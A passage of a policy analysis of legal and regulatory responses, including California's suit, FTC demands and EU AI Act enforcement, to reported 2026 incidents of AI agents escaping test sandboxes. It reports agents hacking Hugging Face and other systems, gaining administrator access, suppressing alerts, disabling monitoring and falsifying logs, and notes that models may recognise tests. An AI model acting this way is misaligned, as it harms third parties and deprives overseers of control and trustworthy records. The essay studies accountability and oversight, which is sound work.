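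The complaint is weaker where it faults OpenAI for deliberately leaving out or removing safeguards when it experiments with its models. Testers often do this for a good reason, since they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. UK AISI switched off the developers' misuse filters in its own hacking exercise. The state has a better argument about containment and monitoring, which matter more when the filters are off.

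OpenAI could also argue that its customers did not care about the testing of unreleased models. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to draft emails may never have read about sandboxes. The state could reply that OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems and, it alleges, obtained administrator-level access to critical ones. A business that stores confidential documents with OpenAI would probably want to know that.

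### Whether the suit uses SB 53

The complaint's title page cites the unfair competition law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Neither *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) nor *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (CyberScoop, 2026) mentions a claim under SB 53.

California could still use SB 53 indirectly. The unfair competition law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so the state can treat a breach of almost any other law as a violation of it, and SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework. If OpenAI promised continuous monitoring and did not provide it, the same evidence might prove both violations. But the unfair competition law has advantages for Bonta over SB 53. It covers statements OpenAI made before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, has no exception for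 misleading statements made in good faith, and applies to promises that have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2). If it counted each of 100,000 customers who had read a misleading statement, the maximum would be $500 million. California courts have accepted very large counts. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, calculated at $1,250 per violation.

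Boone reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue. This could cost OpenAI more than the penalties, but the state would have to work out how much OpenAI earned by monitoring its tests badly. A company may save a few million dollars on monitoring, or gain far more by releasing a model a month early.

A deception claim may not make AI safer, because OpenAI could avoid the next one by deleting the word "continuous" instead of improving its monitoring. Developers can similarly avoid fines under SB 53 by promising less. The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI promised, so a developer that had promised nothing would be equally exposed to it.

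### The nuisance claim

Under California law, a public nuisance is something that harms the health, safety or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, such as a factory that fills a neighbourhood with smoke. The state has to prove that the interference with the public is substantial, meaning the harm is serious, and unreasonable, meaning the harm outweighs the usefulness of the conduct. It also has to prove that the defendant's conduct was a substantial cause of the harm.

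The attack on Hugging Face alone would probably not be enough, because a public nuisance must affect a considerable number of people. The state therefore needs to show a pattern. It alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. It argues that any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk. OpenAI's statement that most of the incidents were minor is a better defence to the nuisance claim than to the deception claim, because a trivial risk is not a public nuisance but a company can still mislead people about it.

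Bonta must also show that OpenAI's testing is still dangerous, because a judge cannot stop an attack that ended in July. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since then. Headwaters Wire reports that the company paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and resumed on October 1. If the state can show that little changed in those six days, the pause would help its case by suggesting that OpenAI saw a danger and carried on.

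California courts have ruled both ways in earlier nuisance cases over dangerous products. In 2017 an appeal court upheld most of a judgment against three lead paint companies. They or their predecessors had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing that it could poison children. In 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected a similar claim against makers of opioid painkillers, finding no evidence that their marketing had led doctors to write medically inappropriate prescriptions. The OpenAI case differs from both because nobody thinks the company's assurances about sandboxes caused the attack, so the state's nuisance claim has to rest on how OpenAI ran the tests.

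OpenAI's best defence may be that it did roughly what its competitors did. CyberScoop reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. Courts do not always accept common practice as reasonable, because a whole industry can be careless. But a judge might hesitate to declare one company's testing a nuisance if every large developer tests the same way.

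In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office said that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The state wants the court to end the nuisance and order OpenAI to change how it works. A useful order would require specific measures, such as a record of every test run, a monitor that the agents cannot switch off and a report to the state within a day of any escape, because violations would be easy to prove. An order to "test safely" would only postpone the argument about what safe testing is. A state that wins on the core harm can then have new information duties imposed, as prosecutors did when Carnival's probation brought auditors onto its ships.

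### How records help to prove the danger

OpenAI's own documents could help the state with almost every part of the nuisance claim. The state can use logs to prove what the agents did, and reports of earlier escapes to show that OpenAI should have foreseen another one. That is why it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. The published framework can partly replace the missing standard of care, because it lists the precautions OpenAI thought necessary, and the company would find it hard to argue in court that they were unreasonable.

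In the earlier invented example, a regulator with an 80% chance of proving each of conduct, fault, causation and damage had a 41% chance of winning. If the defendant's own records raise the chances on conduct and fault to 95% but leave causation and damage at 80%, the overall chance rises to about 58% (0.95² × 0.8²).

The state alleges that OpenAI either ignored or missed signs of the earlier escapes. An email showing that an engineer saw the signs and carried on would be strong evidence that the company knew of the danger. If nobody noticed them, the state has evidence of poor monitoring but not of knowledge. Its lawyers cannot tell which is true without the internal records they say OpenAI has withheld.

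The state's evidence came from the subpoena and from what OpenAI and others chose to publish. No reporting law produced any of it, because the attack fell outside SB 53's definition of an incident. A broader reporting duty would have given the state a dated list of incidents before the attack, and Bonta might have been able to act on the first few.

### Other suits and the complaint of selective enforcement

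Pusateri said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. The BBC noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed attacks by their models. Bonta had not sued any of them when he filed against OpenAI.

Selective enforcement is rarely a good defence in court. A driver caught speeding cannot escape the fine by pointing out that others were speeding too, and companies generally have to show that the state chose them for an improper reason, such as their political speech. But selective enforcement still matters for legitimacy, because people who think the state picks its targets unfairly will trust its findings less.

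Bonta had ordinary reasons to begin with OpenAI. Its agents had attacked another company for more than two days, and he alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. He also had good reason to check whether OpenAI had kept an earlier agreement with him. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by Politico, he approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 in return for binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

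The pressure on OpenAI comes from both parties. Bonta is a Democrat, but the attorneys general of Iowa and Pennsylvania, who joined the demand for transparency, are Republicans. So is Florida's, who had already sued the company in June over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. Like California's suit, Florida's combines claims of deception with a claim of public nuisance. Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* counts ten claims in all, including negligence and product liability, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. Boone reports that at least eight states are already suing OpenAI over its chatbot.

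A nonprofit had also sued OpenAI over the attack itself, rather than over what the company had said about safety. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed its suit on September 29 under California's computer crime law. The group must show that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission, or caused somebody else to, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It relies on another California law, in force since January, which bars a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". The group must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, so the suit alleges that the company knew its agents were running out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," the group said, as quoted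 by Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

After opening its formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. This weakens the complaint that the state singled OpenAI out. OpenAI will have a better argument if another developer's agents carry out a similar attack and Bonta takes no action.

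### Whether candid companies are easier to sue

A more serious worry is that developers will respond to the suit by disclosing less. Boone reports that, besides the figure of more than 80 incidents, the complaint draws on two of OpenAI's recent publications. In October the company revealed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures were useful to other developers but are now evidence against OpenAI.

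A suit filed four days before California's relies even more on what companies have said. In its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of developing AI they cannot control. The nonprofits quote many warnings by the companies' own leaders, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law requires companies to warn investors of serious risks, so Anthropic could not safely have omitted this one.

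The four other incidents in the nonprofits' opening paragraph all involve OpenAI or Anthropic. They include attempts to hack a university library in New Mexico and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These two companies may have looked harder for incidents or published more of them, so their agents are not necessarily the most dangerous.

However, not every defendant was sued because of its candour. The nonprofits also sued SpaceX, quoting its chief executive, Elon Musk, on the dangers of AI in general. California sued OpenAI but not Anthropic, Google or Meta, which had also disclosed incidents. Hugging Face noticed the July attack itself, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long. The deception claim is mainly about reassuring statements, not admissions. On this evidence, disclosure makes a suit easier to win but has little effect on whom the state sues.

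A developer is probably most tempted to stay silent about an incident when it affects nobody outside the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's agents damage its own systems. If it discloses this, it has a 40% chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $20 million. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the incident comes out and costs it the same $50 million, an expected cost of $5 million. A court could make the two expected costs equal by adding $150 million for concealment or by reducing the payment for disclosed incidents by three quarters. If the agents had instead attacked another company, outsiders might have a 60% chance of discovering it. Staying silent would then have an expected cost of $30 million, so the developer would do better to disclose the incident even without a special incentive.

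Internal incidents also give the earliest warning. A judge setting penalties under the unfair competition law can consider how serious and deliberate a violation was, so a candid developer could receive a lower penalty. But the law does not guarantee one, and a developer's lawyers are unlikely to rely on a judge's leniency.

Nike reacted in this way to an earlier California lawsuit. In the late 1990s it publicly defended working conditions in the foreign factories that made its shoes, and an activist, Marc Kasky, sued it under the same unfair competition law. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that Nike's statements were commercial speech, so the company could be liable if they were misleading. Nike then withheld its next corporate responsibility report. It settled the case in 2003, and in 2005 it published a new report that listed its factories. The lawsuit seems to have silenced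 Nike for a while, but customers and activists still wanted the information. AI developers may also start talking again, though a gap of two or three years would matter much more in AI than in shoemaking.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The federal government has begun to use a similar power. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the FTC confirmed subpoenas to both companies in mid-October, as part of an investigation that began that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reports that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny,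 describes an industry-wide investigation into AI's danger to consumers' digital security.

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. As in California, the agency does not have to prove intent. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. Unfairness is closer to the core harm, so it is harder to prove. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the patients could hardly have avoided the injury, but the FTC would still have to show that the developer's practices made such an attack likely.

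In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's quickest way of obtaining refunds for consumers. Since the agency can rarely fine first offenders, its main tool is an order, which can lead to heavy penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook settled charges of deceiving users about privacy in 2012 without a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. But an order has to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeal court threw out one that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have a reasonable data security programme, because it did not make clear what the company had to do. An FTC order that required an AI developer to "use reasonable safeguards" might fail for the same reason.

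Deception is also a flexible charge that an administration could use against companies it dislikes. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, which left only Republicans. That August a federal judge blocked the agency's demand for documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of frightening people to win favourable regulation.

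None of this shows the AI investigation is political. The incidents were real, and the FTC sent demands to Anthropic's competitors too. But FTC investigations are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the agency treats the companies alike, and a demand can hurt a company long before anyone proves a violation. Anthropic has said this demand could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. If the FTC eventually charges only one developer, it could answer suspicions of favouritism by publishing the incidents it examined at every company and explaining why it chose that developer.

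## The EU AI Act and outside evaluators: pairing records with direct testing

California's SB 53 gives the state no power to test a developer's models. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, test a model, demand the developer's records about it, and compare the two. If a developer claims in its risk assessment that a model cannot break out of its test environment, and the Commission's experts see it break out, they have evidence both that the model is dangerous and that the assessment is wrong.

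The act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It sets heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", mostly those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Which duties are easiest to prove

A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must write technical documentation covering, for example, the model's design, its training and the computing power used. The developer must give this documentation to the Commission on request, so the Commission can find a violation if it asks for the documents and does not receive them.

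The developer must also publish a summary of its training data, and anyone can check online whether it is missing. The Commission's template asks for the main datasets and the websites the developer copied the most data from. Proving that a summary is false is much harder than proving that it is missing, because only the developer has the data files.

The act also requires developers to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Commission can easily check that the policy exists, but checking that a developer follows it takes more work. A publisher's server logs might show that the developer's software ignored a notice refusing permission to copy the site, but they won't show whether the developer got the same articles from a pirate library.

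A developer can do all this and still sell a dangerous model. The duties for models with systemic risk address the danger more directly. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The Commission can easily prove that a developer made no risk assessment. But to prove that an assessment was inadequate, it needs experts to say what a good one would have contained, and the developer will have its own experts.

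Incident reporting falls in between. The act requires a report "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. These range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 for serious injury, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A breach can therefore be reportable even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Officials in California decided that the same attack did not meet their state's threshold.

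### Demanding answers and testing models

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York or California.

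The same maximum applies if a developer breaks one of its duties, fails to answer a formal demand for information, gives a false or incomplete answer, refuses access to a model, or ignores a demand to fix a problem. The Commission has to show only that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

Suppose the Commission has a 30% chance of proving that a developer's safeguards were inadequate and a 95% chance of proving that the developer refused to let it test the model. If the fine for either violation is €1 billion, the developer's expected fine is €950 million if it refuses and €300 million if it cooperates, so even a developer with poor safeguards does better by cooperating. In practice, the fine must reflect how serious the violation was, so the fine for refusing may be lower.

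Lying may be more tempting, because if the Commission has a 10% chance of detecting a false answer, the expected fine is only €100 million when the full fine is €1 billion. Testing the model is one way to raise that chance.

The Commission can test a model when the developer's documents do not settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through the developer's API or for the source code, and it can appoint independent experts. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the detailed rules, which took effect on August 10 and cover how developers must provide access and how the Commission chooses the experts. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the developer can see the file and respond in writing to the preliminary findings. These steps slow the Commission down, but they give developers less reason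 to call the process unfair.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of this panel of independent scientists can send the Commission an alert about a model. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the developer to take action.

A test is most useful as evidence when it contradicts a record. Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards stopped all of 200 attempts to make a model help with a cyberattack, and the Commission's experts repeat the attempts and succeed 30 times. The developer might answer that it has since changed the model, or that the experts used different settings. The Commission can rebut this only if it has records of exactly which version and settings the developer tested. If all 200 of the experts' attempts fail, the Commission learns less, because the model may have recognised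 the test.

The Commission also has few people to do this work. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 people in the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, worked on AI safety. They cannot retest every version of every model, so they will have to use the developers' records to decide what to test.

### The first four months

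In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule. But models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing document for an older model may not yet be a violation.

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal demands, headed "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their heavier duties. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

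Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked about security, including how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access developers gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. These companies had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions.

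Many developers had published little or nothing about their data, according to Euractiv. The Commission could quickly have proved that summaries were missing, but it still began with a letter. A company that ignores the letter receives a second demand, and risks a fine if it ignores that too. This makes enforcement more legitimate by giving careless companies time to comply, but a developer may conclude that it can safely wait for the letter before complying.

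After the summer's hacking incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about them, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on October 9, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The same day, Virkkunen said the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

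Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisation. A spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". Four months after its powers began, the Commission had not formally opened a case against either company. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that campaigners were already urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

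### Whether the act covers a model still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic have a strong defence, because their models were being tested when they broke into other organisations. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the first information requests, points out that the act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer's most capable model could therefore fall outside the act during the months when staff are learning how dangerous it is. Lawyers made a similar objection in October, according to Constantin.

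The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The act gives this some support, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that may stem from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat everything a developer builds on one large training run as the same model. If an escaped model was a further-trained version of one already on sale, the Commission could argue that the escaped model was also on the market.

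The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The attack on Hugging Face, a real company, does not clearly fall under that exclusion, because the act uses the phrase for planned trials of a product and OpenAI did not plan to attack anyone.

Charging a company with refusing to answer would raise the same dispute, because the Commission may demand only information it needs to check compliance with the act. A developer could therefore refuse to answer questions about an exempt test, and a court would have to decide what the act covers before it could uphold a fine. OpenAI escaped its Italian privacy fine because of a similar question about the regulator's authority.

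### How record-keeping changes the people who do it

Required records also change how employees work, sometimes in ways that make the records worse. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of companies that wanted people to work in the office but counted visits by card taps at the door. Some employees tapped in, had a coffee and went home. Amazon responded by requiring visits to last at least two hours.

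Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who worked with algorithmic systems, recruiting them through an online platform. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes were positive. One said that colleagues "became more serious" about documenting what was relevant. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. In the worst example, people altered large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

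The survey does not show that a quarter of AI records are false. Some of the 23 were describing employees who avoided the system because they were bad with computers. Most respondents had five years' experience or less, and they worked in many industries, such as commerce and finance, rather than at frontier developers. They could report only the evasion they had noticed, so they may have missed well-hidden cases.

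Only 31% of respondents said their organisation kept records to comply with the law, while 74% said it kept them to monitor or improve the system. Engineers who falsify the logs they use to fix a model make their own work harder, so those logs are probably more reliable than documents written for a regulator. The AI Office could ask for them when it checks a risk assessment, just as OSHA's auditors used medical records to check injury logs.

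*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies try to make AI fair, safe and understandable. Studies up to 2022 often found no documentation of this work. More recent ones describe standard documents, staff assigned to write them, and internal databases of user-reported failures. Some employees' performance reviews now depend partly on the quality of their documentation.

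The review also found signs of symbolic compliance, in which a company follows the form of a rule without serving its purpose. In regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave anyone the expertise or support to do it. Some practitioners worried that documentation would become a compliance exercise. Deng and colleagues want regulators to care more about whether a company answers for its systems than about whether it follows the procedure. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI, but outside researchers have made the same point about compliance for years.

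Nobody knows whether the extra documentation made the systems safer. Two thirds of the studies relied on interviews, and only two of the 161 ran a controlled experiment.

### The case for compulsory documents

Casper and colleagues are more optimistic about paperwork, provided the law requires a risk assessment that courts and the public can examine. A developer then cannot protect itself by writing nothing down. If it describes a danger but does nothing about it, the document is proof that it knew, and it looks careless if it leaves out a danger that its competitors describe. Its safest course is to find the danger and reduce it. Casper and colleagues call this the "7D effect", short for the duty to due diligence from discoverable documentation of dangerous deeds.

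To strengthen the effect, they would let courts compare a developer's documents with those of similar companies, which would help with the missing standard of care. If four developers tested whether their agents could escape and a fifth did not, a judge could ask the fifth to explain why. In early 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against their 15 goals for gathering evidence. The EU fully met nine, more than any other, but none of the seven gave courts the power to compare companies' documents.

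The comparison works badly if all the developers are careless in the same way. They might even copy one another's wording, since a document that matches the industry's is hard to criticise. The 7D effect is also a prediction about incentives that nobody has measured in AI companies, though it fits the survey evidence fairly well. Records improved some organisations, and people cheated where they knew when the auditor would arrive and leave.

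### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor stationed permanently inside a company is harder to fool than one who visits. On October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the summer's incidents, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The METR employees can publish their findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

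In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and with Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could matter a great deal if OpenAI replaces the model before the report appears. The scope matters too, as it did when METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack left out OpenAI's security failures.

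Evaluators with this kind of access could establish many things that an outside regulator would struggle to prove, such as whether a monitor was running or whether an engineer had reported a warning sign. Their presence would also make it riskier to tidy up the records before an audit. However, they could not measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, or prove that a model which behaved well in front of them will behave well elsewhere. They also could not report on an unrecorded conversation that they didn't hear.

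The comparison with bank examiners makes the companies look better than they should in one respect. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot lawfully shut them out, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. However, American law keeps most of the bank examiners' findings secret, while METR can tell the public what it finds.

Access is also of limited use if nobody has to act on the findings. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its examiners when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks had. The examiners had found many of the problems, but neither they nor the bank had fixed them in time.

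Evaluators also face the risk that a court will order them to testify and that companies will then show them less. This risk will grow if states sue more often. A government could protect evaluators' working notes from lawsuits and let anyone use their published reports, but this would keep some of the best evidence out of court.

### Amodei's proposed law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for making parts of this compulsory in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His proposed law would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. It would also allow the government to block risky training and require developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

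A violation of the waiting period would be easy to prove, since computer logs would show whether engineers started using the model on day 40. It would also be closer to the core harm than most proxy violations, because the wait gives evaluators time to find a danger before the model can do much inside the company. But the law would have to define "much stronger", and a developer could release five slightly stronger models in a row and never have to wait. The dispute over that definition would resemble the one over what counts towards a compute threshold.

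The power to block training would work differently, because the government could act before any harm occurred. If the developer appealed, the government would still have to persuade a court that the training was risky. A law would also have to specify who may publish the evaluators' findings, which the companies currently decide when they negotiate access.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices, so the law would probably cost it less than a rival that has none. That advantage is a reason to look closely at the details, but it does not make outside testing a bad idea.

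### Making the developer explain missing records

Courts can also make the harm easier to prove by changing who has to prove it. In 1946 the US Supreme Court heard a claim by workers at a Michigan pottery that they had not been paid for all their time. The law required employers to keep records of working hours. The court held that if an employer's records are inadequate, workers need only offer enough evidence for a reasonable estimate, and the employer then has to disprove it. Otherwise, the employer would benefit from failing to keep proper records.

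A similar rule for AI would remove a large incentive to lose evidence. In the earlier example, the regulator had an 80% chance of proving each of four points, and so a 41% chance of winning. If losing would mean owing $1 billion, a developer with complete records expects to pay about $410 million. If the developer destroys its logs, the chance of proving conduct and fault might fall to 30% each, which would cut the regulator's overall chance to about 6% and the developer's expected payment to $58 million. Destroying the logs would then save the developer about $350 million, so a $1 million fine for a missing record would do little to deter it. If the court instead presumed conduct and fault, and the developer could disprove each only 20% of the time, the regulator's chance of winning would return to 41%.

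The EU has adopted part of this idea. Its revised rules on defective products, which cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, let a court presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. In 2022 the Commission also proposed letting courts presume that a company was at fault if it defied an order to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw that proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

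Those rules help only individuals who have been injured or have lost property or data, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use them. They also apply only to products on the market, so they do not cover a model that escapes during internal testing.

American federal courts are more cautious about lost computer records. They generally let a jury assume that missing files were unfavourable only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. This rule protects a business whose hard drive fails, but it is poorly suited to AI. OpenAI presumably did not intend its models to falsify their logs during the Hugging Face attack, so the rule might not help someone suing over the missing entries.

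A rule that shifted the burden of proof regardless of intent would give developers a reason to keep logs where their models cannot alter them. To be fair to developers, the rule should cover only records the law clearly required, and it should let them answer with other evidence, such as backups or a cloud company's files. Even then, a developer might lose because it could not explain a gap in its records, and the public would not learn whether its model had done the damage. If a model escaped without hurting anyone, there would usually be no claim for damages in which a court could apply the rule.
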